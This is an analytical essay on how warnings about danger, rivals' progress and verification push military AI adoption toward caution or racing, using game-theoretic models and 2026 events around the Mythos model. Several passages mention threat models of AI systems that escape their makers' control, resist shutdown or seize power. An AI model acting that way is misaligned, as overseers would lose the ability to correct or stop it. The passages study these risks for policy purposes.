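# How risk information shifts decisions toward caution or acceleration in military AI adoption

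## The decisions and the kinds of information that bear on them

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use or that developers build for them. The term covers software that orders spare parts or sorts intelligence reports, as well as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Adoption is the decision to buy, field or widen the use of these systems, and it includes deciding how much testing and human control to require. The officials who make these decisions hear many warnings about AI, and the same warning can lead one to ask for more testing and another to ask for the system sooner.

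On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Plans for federal vetting of the most advanced models followed. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump put off signing a first version of an executive order in May because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. On 2 June he signed an order under which developers may choose to give the government up to a month with a model before releasing it.

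The US Army drew a different conclusion from the same capability. In late April it held a cyber defence exercise with technology companies and planned to start fielding and testing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, soon afterwards. "We need these capabilities now," an Army cyber adviser told reporters, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Both responses were consistent with the announcement, because a tool that finds hidden flaws threatens everyone whose software has them and gives an advantage to whoever uses it first.

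### What officials decide

A defence ministry usually has to decide not only whether to adopt an AI system but also how fast, for which tasks, after what testing and with how much human control. Its government also decides whether to accept international limits on any of these choices. The answers can differ by task. An air force might let software predict engine failures after light testing, require an analyst to review every target that similar software suggests, and keep such software away from nuclear weapons altogether.

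A cautious military can therefore still adopt AI. Panter, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, warns the Pentagon against both overestimating AI, which breeds overconfidence, and underestimating it, which gives faster opponents an advantage. He recommends deploying systems in phases, evaluating them continuously and building an in-house team that can check vendors' claims. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight, and thinks gutting them could slow adoption because soldiers will use AI only as far as they trust it.

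Caution also comes in degrees. The draft order that Trump rejected in May gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the one he signed gave it 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order is more cautious than no review at all but less cautious than the draft. Human control also varies in degree and can exist only on paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* argues that a human in the loop means little unless that person can actually exercise judgment. Whether a warning "made a government more cautious" is therefore several questions, and a ministry may well respond to one warning by both buying sooner and testing longer.

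By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial AI models, and about half a million of them used it almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure. Maven, a system that combines intelligence data and speeds up targeting, had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Steckler judged that most US systems were still narrow aids to intelligence, targeting and logistics. The Pentagon's AI chief said American allies lacked the resources to match even that (The Next Web, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace*).

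### Four kinds of information

People use "risk information" loosely to mean at least four things, which affect these decisions differently.

Evidence of danger is information that a technology may fail, escape control or cause catastrophe, whoever uses it. Examples would include a test in which a targeting program mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, or an argument that future systems may resist shutdown. People often exaggerate such evidence when they repeat it. In June 2026 an unnamed US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", which is a stronger claim, since finding a flaw is only part of breaking in. Both statements appear in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government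 systems, official says* (2026).

Information about rivals covers what they can do, are building or intend to do. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that a Chinese parade of autonomous drones "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. A parade shows that a state owns certain machines but gives much less evidence of how they would perform in a war. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that the case against pacing American AI development misreads China's capabilities. The title refers to a Soviet missile lead that many Americans feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist.

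*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In it, Karl Mueller argues that leaders may attack first if they fear that a rival's AGI will soon let it destroy their nuclear forces in a single strike, even if such a strike is not technically possible. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long period during which states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the hazard, because competitors cut corners on safety. On information, Kreps worries that states know too little about each other, while Brundage worries that they act too little on what they know about the technology.

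How much winning would be worth is a separate question, and officials tend to describe the benefits as large. In CyberScoop's *Pentagon cyber official calls advanced AI 'revolutionary warfare'*, a senior Pentagon cyber official said that models like Mythos meant "not evolutionary warfare, but revolutionary warfare". Harper reported that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Steckler accepts that AI made those strikes faster and more numerous, but finds that they brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights. A target count measures only activity, since a government could hit many more targets without achieving its war aims.

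James Fearon, another contributor to the AGI collection, argues that even AGI would not give a state the largest prize, the ability to safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements, systems cut off from outside networks and other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, coming second is less disastrous than many strategists assume, and a government has more room for caution even if it learns nothing new about the technology's dangers.

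The remaining kind of information concerns verification, or whether one state could tell that another was keeping a promise to hold back. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about this for AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are often functionally the same, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to be sure. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. A workable method would make restraint more attractive even if estimates of the danger did not change.

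Speakers often mix these kinds of information. According to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that Mythos-like models now let people exploit flaws faster but also patch them faster, and that American companies were fortunately ahead of Chinese ones. The first claim is about danger, the second is about the technology's value, and the third is about the rival's progress. A listener who treats all three as one message about "risk" cannot tell which of them should change a decision.

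A dispute the following month involved the same distinction. The administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company shut the models off for all customers to comply. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the order. The Associated Press reported that they agreed the Mythos models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. They objected that other models could do this too, and that the order took tools from defenders while adversaries advanced. Further proof of Mythos's abilities would not have answered their objection, because they were arguing about what rivals already had.

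Much of the theory of arms races concerns how these pieces combine. For example, whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma depends on both the danger and the prize. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race between them.

### Existential risk and the arms-race frame

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This definition excludes a war that kills millions but from which humanity recovers, as well as nearly all the accidents that military AI could cause today.

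The arms-race frame describes AI development as a contest between states in which falling behind is the main danger. American policy reflects this frame. The White House's AI Action Plan calls on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, and the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 directs the department to become an "AI-first" force. The frame also affects how officials interpret proposals for restraint. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer, asked about calls to slow AI development, answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That answer follows naturally from the frame, but it assumes that a slowdown would be one-sided and that AI development is a kind of armament. The frame is also loosely defined. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues note that its papers share no single definition of a race. Jim Mitre, one of those editors, described five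 separate races between the United States and China alone in an article with Colin Kahl.

A warning about AI may concern the systems that armed forces use now or much more capable future ones. The chief worries about present systems are accidents, such as a program misidentifying a target, and escalation, in which AI speeds up or worsens a crisis until it leads to war or a larger war. The worry about more advanced systems is loss of control, meaning that their makers can no longer correct or stop them. The Federation of American Scientists describes three competing views of AI. Some analysts expect models that improve themselves to become far more capable than people and perhaps uncontrollable. Others think the technology is mostly hype, and others that it is powerful but "normal" and that institutions will absorb it over decades.

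A reasonable official may give these dangers different weight, partly because the evidence for them differs. Testers can reproduce a failure of an existing system and argue about what it means. Several studies found that commercial language models escalated unpredictably in simulated crises, often as far as nuclear use. Panter reports a counter-study in which simple instructions, such as telling the model to "be cautious", greatly reduced the escalation, and he concludes that the alarm was overdone. That result weakens the claim that such models are inherently warlike. It also means that a sentence of instructions can change how readily a model recommends force, which is a good reason to test each system in the form officers will use. Testers cannot run such experiments on the systems that matter most for loss of control, because those systems do not yet exist. On that danger, officials have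 to rely on forecasts, arguments and signs from weaker models, and proof might come too late to act on.

The dangers also differ in who can reduce them. A military that tests its targeting software carefully protects its own troops and the civilians near its targets, whatever its rival does. But if any sufficiently advanced system might escape control and harm everyone, one country's care only partly protects it, because the disaster could begin in a rival's laboratory. An official who takes this second danger more seriously may therefore want an international agreement more, or may conclude that the most careful country should build such a system first. No military gain would make up for human extinction, whereas a commander can accept a certain rate of smaller accidents if the gain is large enough, as commanders do with aircraft.

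### What the evidence can show

Researchers have used several methods to study how such information changes decisions, and each method has its own limits. A game theorist makes assumptions about what each state can do, what it knows and what it stands to gain or lose, then works out how a rational state would behave. The conclusions follow necessarily from the assumptions. The theorist can also change one assumption at a time to find out which facts would lead racing states to hold back. But this work cannot establish whether leaders in Washington or Beijing perceive the gains and losses that the theorist assumed.

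Experiments study real people instead of assuming a rational player. In a survey experiment, randomly assigned groups read different information, such as a warning about accidents or a report of a rival's progress, and then give their opinions. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute differences in the groups' answers to the information. But they observe only opinions or moves in a stylised game, and participants know that no war will follow if they choose badly. An ordinary survey, without random groups, records what people think at a given moment but provides little evidence of why.

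Case records, such as orders, memoirs, budgets and archives, cover decisions that had real consequences, but they lack a control group. Trump's June order came two months after the Mythos announcement, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were also fighting over a contract in those months, so we can't know what he would have signed without Mythos. For recent cases, much of the record is also still secret, and the public part is largely what officials chose to say. The Pentagon official who announced in September that Maven's users had doubled also used his appearance to press Congress for money for secure data centres, as Harper reported. He therefore had a reason to present demand as urgent, though his figure may still be right.

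## How evidence of danger changes the choice between racing and restraint

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to race to build a powerful military AI system or hold back. Each state values winning the race alone at 1, mutual restraint at 0.7, a race that both enter at 0.5, being left behind at 0.2 and disaster at 0. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If either state races, there is a probability p of a disaster that ruins both, for instance because the system escapes control. The states choose at the same time, and each wants the highest expected value, which here means the value of an outcome multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

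| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0.7 | 0.2 × (1 − p) |
| State races | 1 × (1 − p) | 0.5 × (1 − p) |

When p is 0.1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 0.9 by racing and 0.7 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 0.45 by racing and 0.18 by holding back. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0.45 when they could have had 0.7 by both holding back.

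Suppose new evidence convinces both governments that p is 0.4. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth only 0.6, less than mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too. The better choice changes at p = 0.3, where racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same. Against a racing rival, however, racing is still worth 0.3 and holding back only 0.12. Racing remains the better response to a racing rival at every p below 1, because the disaster would strike both states whoever caused it and so reduces both values by the same proportion. The evidence has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is each side's best choice if and only if it expects the other to hold back. Other writers call this a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

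Governments are rarely certain what a rival will do. At p = 0.35, a state must be about 80% sure that its rival will show restraint before holding back is the better choice. At p = 0.4 it must be 64% sure, and at p = 0.6 only 29%. Stronger evidence of danger therefore lets a state choose restraint with less trust in its rival, though it always needs some.

Both governments also have to believe the evidence. If one puts p at 0.4 and the other at 0.1, the less worried state will race whatever the other does, and the more worried state, if it knows this, should race too. A secret warning that reaches only one government may therefore not change what either does.

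Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same switch in a model for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI, and acceleration by either one imposes a cost on both. Mutual caution becomes stable once that cost exceeds what a country expects to gain by accelerating against a cautious rival. For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, the expected gain is 1.6, so any shared cost above 1.6 makes mutual caution stable. But in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to share information about the risks and verify each other's commitments.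 Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that the switch depends on how bad disaster would be relative to how good winning would be, not on how bad losing would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the post's formula gives a threshold of only 10%. The illustration's threshold of 0.3 likewise doesn't depend on the value of being left behind. That value still affects how much confidence a state needs in its rival. At p = 0.4, if being left behind were worth 0 instead of 0.2, the required confidence would rise from 64% to 75%.

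### When a state's own racing adds to the danger

The illustration assumes that a second racer does not raise the chance of disaster, which probably understates the danger of racing. Two hurried projects create two chances for something to go wrong, and each may cut more corners because it is competing with the other.

Suppose that a rival racing alone creates a danger of p = 0.3. Holding back is then worth 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. Joining in is worth 0.5 times the chance that the joint race ends safely, so restraint is better only if joining raises the danger from 0.3 to more than 0.72, which is a large increase. If the two projects each carried an independent 30% risk, the joint danger would be 51%, and joining in would still be better. Each project's independent risk would have to exceed 60% for holding back alone to be the better choice.

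*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the same issue for AI systems that design better AI systems. In its game, a party gains 1 by starting such a process, and each process does expected damage r to everyone. If the damage adds up, a party should refrain whenever r is above 1, even if its rival goes ahead, because its own process does it more damage than the 1 it gains. When r is between 0.5 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and when r is below 0.5, both parties are better off going ahead.

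If the damage does not add up, perhaps because such processes are either safe for everyone or fatal for everyone, the parties instead face an assurance game when r is above 1. Conitzer compares them to two tenants of a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other did not, but a tenant whose neighbour already lights them gains no safety by not lighting any. He suggests that both tenants might light candles out of habit, having long used ones too small to start a fire. Armed forces used to competing over fairly safe AI systems could likewise expect to compete over dangerous ones. Conitzer thinks the truth about the risks probably lies between his two cases.

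A state can also benefit from pausing alone if it might still win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. In the model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's conduct, and is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused to work on safety. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad to justify pausing. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers these thresholds to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because the reward for racing is then less certain. The lower thresholds depend heavily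 on the assumption that a paused state can still win, and that its win would be perfectly safe.

Many accidents with present military AI would mainly hurt the state that rushed to adopt it. If, in the illustration, a racing state alone bears the accident risk and gains nothing from its rival's accidents, holding back against a racing rival is better than racing once p exceeds 0.6, because restraint leaves the state with a payoff of 0.2 and no accident risk. A credible report that a targeting program fails in combat can therefore justify delay without any agreement, whereas a warning of human extinction may not, even though extinction is far worse.

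### Evidence of danger as evidence of power

The discussion so far has varied only the danger and kept the prize for winning the race fixed, but real evidence often changes both. The abilities that made Mythos alarming also made the US Army want such tools.

Suppose a government concludes from a test that p is 0.35 instead of 0.1, but also that winning alone would be worth 1.2 instead of 1. Racing against a restrained rival now brings 0.65 × 1.2, or 0.78, which is more than the 0.7 from mutual restraint. The government therefore still has reason to race, even though its estimate of the danger has more than tripled. If the prize had stayed at 1, racing would have brought 0.65 and restraint would have been better. With a prize of 1.2, restraint is better only if p exceeds about 0.42, and with a prize of 2, only if p exceeds 0.65.

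Evidence that a system is incompetent lowers the prize as well as raising p. A program that mistakes buses for missile launchers, for example, is dangerous because it does its job badly, which also makes it less valuable. If p rises only to 0.2 but the prize falls to 0.8, racing is worth 0.64 and the state should hold back. A modest warning about incompetence can therefore strengthen the case for restraint more than a much graver warning about a system that works too well.

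In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the power expected of superintelligence is itself evidence that building it is dangerous. Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would overwhelm the armed forces of any other great power. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system that strong would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up, and that loss of control is in theory most likely during such fast growth. Rivals who believed in such an advantage would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If it did succeed, whoever controlled the system at home might be too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

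This is a good argument against anyone who expects superintelligence to be all-powerful in war but treats losing control of it as a minor accident. It does not show that losing control is likely, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that question. A government could accept that the disaster would be immense and still think its engineers would probably prevent it. Whether evidence that superintelligence would be very powerful favours restraint depends on how much it raises the expected harm compared with the benefit of winning the race.

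### The case against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no state's interest, even the likely winner's. They are responding to people who believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who owns it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Their argument revises the payoffs those people assume, as follows. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

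| Payoff to a state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers they list include AI systems that seize power, people who misuse AGI, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Technical work that makes AI follow its makers' intentions would directly address only the first. The others need laws, agreements and institutions, which take more time to build than a race allows. A race also weakens technical safety work. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next, and a test that reveals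 a danger is of little use if stopping would put the developer too far behind.

They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep when spies can steal a finished model and rivals can sabotage or bomb data centres. A sudden acceleration in AI progress might open a larger gap, but would make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

In this table, the dangers alone lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, but a state still gains by racing against a restrained rival (4 against 3), so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The doubts about dominance remove that gain, and the benefits of cooperation then make mutual restraint the better outcome. Danger would matter more if the table also reduced the payoff to racing alone, since a lone racer can cause a disaster too. As it stands, the conclusion depends heavily on a modest estimate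 of what winning the race is worth and an optimistic view of cooperation.

In a simple payoff table, each state treats the other's choice as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most important claim is that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race, because the rival sees a greater threat of domination and may conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that a race is inevitable can therefore cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the leading powers were not yet in a full race when they wrote, but other researchers dispute this.

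Suppose, in the illustration, that p = 0.4 and that the rival can observe a state's choice and will certainly answer racing with racing. Racing then has a payoff of 0.3, and holding back is better if the rival is more than 31% likely to hold back too, compared with the 64% needed when the two choose independently. Even at p = 0.1, in the original prisoner's dilemma, a 52% chance is enough. These lower thresholds apply only if the rival can see what the first state is doing and neither side can win before the other can respond. The first condition is hard to meet for military AI, because outsiders can rarely tell it from civilian AI.

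In October 2026, the same two philosophers and a colleague addressed the argument to students of international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or help create an AI that no one can control. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. A race could cause war by pushing states to automate nuclear decisions, leaving them unsure who is stronger, and making them fear that the balance of power is about to shift.

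They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack first. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which could lead them to neglect the danger of losing control but also makes preventive war less likely. This makes it difficult to warn governments, because evidence that superintelligence is close might persuade leaders to take safety more seriously but might also persuade them that they should bomb a rival's data centres.

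### If the rival races anyway

A government that accepts all these dangers but is convinced its rival will not stop may reason that most of the danger will exist whatever it does, and that holding back would only add defeat to the risk of disaster. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the most rigorous version of this argument. He compares the payoff of deploying AGI first with that of coming second. If the system goes wrong, both states suffer the same loss, so the severity of the disaster does not affect the choice between leading and following. Tan concludes that states may deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by doing so, and that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not stop them.

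Greater danger can speed up the race if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with 90% probability and its rival's with 70%. It would then expect that building AGI first would reduce the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, and the worse the disaster, the more that reduction is worth. If both states believe they are the safer developer, a warning about AI safety gives each another reason to hurry.

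Tan's result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because he takes a rival's acceleration as the default and asks how a state should respond, while they ask whether two countries should begin to race and include mutual restraint as a possible outcome. Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the case in which neither state deploys, where the size of the disaster would matter most.

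Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more optimistic case for racing in 2024. As Rendall and colleagues recount it, he argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down and work on safety at the critical moment, and would let Washington set the terms of an international safety regime. They object that China might attack before the United States got that far, that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that a government that says it wants global AI dominance may never choose to give up some of its lead for safety.

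Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They regard such certainty as unrealistic, though they also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. The case for joining the race depends heavily on this comparison. The illustration puts disaster at 0 and being left behind at 0.2, so the two are almost equally bad. If disaster is instead worth −9, and a rival racing alone again brings a 30% risk of disaster, joining in is the worse choice once it raises the risk above about 32%, compared with 72% before.

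The case for racing therefore holds only if nothing can change the rival's decision and at least one of three other conditions is met: defeat would be nearly as bad as disaster, a second racer would add almost no danger, or the racer really is safer than its rival. The case for restraint holds only if the rival might respond to it, or if disaster would be far worse than defeat and a second racer would make disaster noticeably more likely. Evidence about the technology can help show how much danger a second racer would add, but it reveals little about whether the rival would respond to restraint.

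A state facing a rival determined to race can reduce the danger without giving up the race itself. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety methods even with an opponent. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

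## How knowing a rival's progress changes the risk each side takes

A state racing a rival to field military AI still has to decide how careful to be. Another year of testing makes a targeting program less likely to malfunction, but it also gives the rival another year to field its own. Researchers call this the safety-performance trade-off, because effort spent making a technology safer does not help win the race for it. How much safety a state gives up depends partly on how close it thinks its rival is. Learning about a rival's progress can therefore change the danger even when nobody learns anything new about the technology.

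In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI and were surprised to find that the danger grew as teams knew more about each other's abilities and their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a more general model of two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that openness about capabilities raises the danger in some races and lowers it in others.

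### How the model works

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each has a research capability, x, that depends on factors such as its wealth and military budget. A state cannot change its x during the race. Each state's x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, regardless of the other state's x.

Each state then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety reduces performance one for one, so a state with capability x performs at x − s. A state with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 performs at 0.3. A rival with capability 0.6 can beat that by cutting its safety to 0.2, which lets it perform at 0.4.

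Better performance makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. If the two states perform at k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is about 2.718 and m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, the winner is a matter of pure luck. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins. Armstrong and colleagues considered only that extreme, and the main thing Emery-Xu and colleagues add is luck.

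The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to its rival, where η stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. When η is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and when η is 0.1, it is only a tenth as bad.

The maximum capability μ determines whether a less capable state can catch up by giving up safety. Giving up all safety raises a state's performance by 1. If μ is 1, that is always enough to catch a fully safe rival. If μ is 3, it is not enough 44% of the time, because the capability gap between the two states is larger than 1.

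### What each state knows

When decisiveness is unlimited, the formulas are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose η is 0.9, so the two states are bitter rivals.

If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same level of safety, s. Suppose one state lowers s by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth ηs more than losing to an equally safe rival, so it expects to gain ηsε/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2η). With μ at 1, safety is 0.56 and the risk of disaster is 44%. With μ at 3, the formula gives more than 1, so both states choose complete safety and there is no risk.

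If each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, a more capable state is already more likely to win, so it would bear more of the harm from unsafe victories and can be more careful. In equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing its choice, a state's safety is x/(1 + η), or x/1.9, up to a maximum of 1. The more capable state always wins. With μ at 1, the winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages 0.35 and the risk is 65%. With μ at 3, any state with a capability above 1.9 is completely safe. The winner takes risks only if both states fall below 1.9, which happens 40% of the time. The chance of disaster then averages one-third, so the overall risk is 13%.

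If both states know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake it. Suppose the gap is 0.45 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The laggard could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, and a victory that risky is worth 0.05. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5), so the laggard has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by η, again capped at 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is η/μ − η²/(3μ²) when μ is at least η, or 63% with μ at 1 and 27% with μ at 3.

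The table gives the risk of disaster for these cases and for a milder rivalry.

| | Neither capability known | Each state knows its own | Both states know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, η = 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| μ = 3, η = 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| μ = 1, η = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 3, η = 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Disclosing each side's progress moves the states from the middle column to the right-hand one. When μ is 1, this barely lowers the risk for bitter rivals but lowers it considerably for milder ones. When μ is 3, it roughly doubles the risk for both.

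When states learn each other's capabilities, they can be more cautious if they are far apart, but they take more risk if they are close. With μ at 1 and η at 0.9, a leader at 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of 0.47. If it learns that its rival is at 0.1, it raises its safety to 0.89, and the risk of disaster falls from 53% to 11%. By contrast, with μ at 3, two states at 2.5 and 2.4 would both choose complete safety if each knew only its own capability. Once they learn that the gap is only 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.11 and the risk rises from zero to 89%.

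The second effect outweighs the first when μ is large because the dangerous situations become rare at different rates. When states know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if both states are weak, which quickly becomes rare as capabilities spread out. When they know both capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, which becomes rare more slowly. If μ doubles from 3 to 6, the risk falls to 3% without disclosure, a quarter of its former level, but only to 14% with disclosure, about half its former level.

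The published article appears to contain a slip. It states that, at unlimited decisiveness, disclosure raises the risk if μ exceeds [(η + 1)³ + η²]/(3η), which is 2.84 when η is 0.9. Under the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' report, the cube should be a square, and even the corrected expression holds only for η up to about 0.62. Solving directly for η = 0.9 gives a threshold of about 1.44. When μ is 2, well below 2.84, the risk is 38% with disclosure and 30% without it. The slip makes disclosure look safer than it is in the model, but it does not change the direction of the result.

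In both models, risk is lowest when states don't know how capable either side is, including themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Such ignorance is of little use as a policy, because a defence ministry cannot forget what its own laboratories can do. The practical choice is between secrecy and openness towards the rival.

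### Why luck makes openness safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues computed the risk at many levels of decisiveness (m), with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9. When m was above about 6, the race was more dangerous if both states knew each other's capabilities than if each knew only its own. Below that level, the reverse was true. As m approached 0, both states chose complete safety in either case because cutting corners no longer improved their chances.

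Luck greatly reduces the risk under disclosure, as the case of two exactly equal states shows. If they know they are equal and decisiveness is unlimited, the slightest cut in safety wins the race, so each undercuts the other until neither has any safety left. When luck also affects the race, a small cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, and the model implies a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. At η = 0.9, the two states' risk of disaster falls from 100% at unlimited decisiveness to 78% when m is 10, 63% when m is 6 and 26% when m is 3. Close rivals cause most of the danger under disclosure, so the overall risk also falls quickly.

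When states keep their progress secret, the danger comes mainly from weak states that do not know whether they are behind. Luck gives these states less reason to change course, because they never learn that the rival is out of reach. Luck also makes a weak and reckless state more likely to win. Less decisive races are safer with or without secrecy, but secrecy slows the improvement.

The figure of 6 comes from one pair of values for μ and η. At those values, secrecy and openness are about equally dangerous when decisiveness is unlimited, with a risk of roughly 49% each. In a race with μ at 3, openness does far more harm at that extreme. Nobody has measured m for a real military technology, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it from how certain the people involved are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44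 tons, so the return on extra effort was uncertain. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready.

If states act on how decisive they think a lead would be, then claims about how AI progresses are a form of risk information. An official who hears that more computing power reliably produces better models has reason to think that a small lead will settle the race, unlike one who hears that the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to cut safety needlessly, and gave excitement about language models as an example. That example is less convincing now because language models have improved so quickly since. But if progress has become more predictable, their model implies that both the race and openness about capabilities are now more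 dangerous.

### When the laggard gambles

In the limiting case of the model, a state that is behind chooses much less safety than the leader, only a tenth as much when η is 0.9. It can do no harm, however, because it never wins and so never gets to use its dangerous technology. A different model shows what can happen without this convenient assumption.

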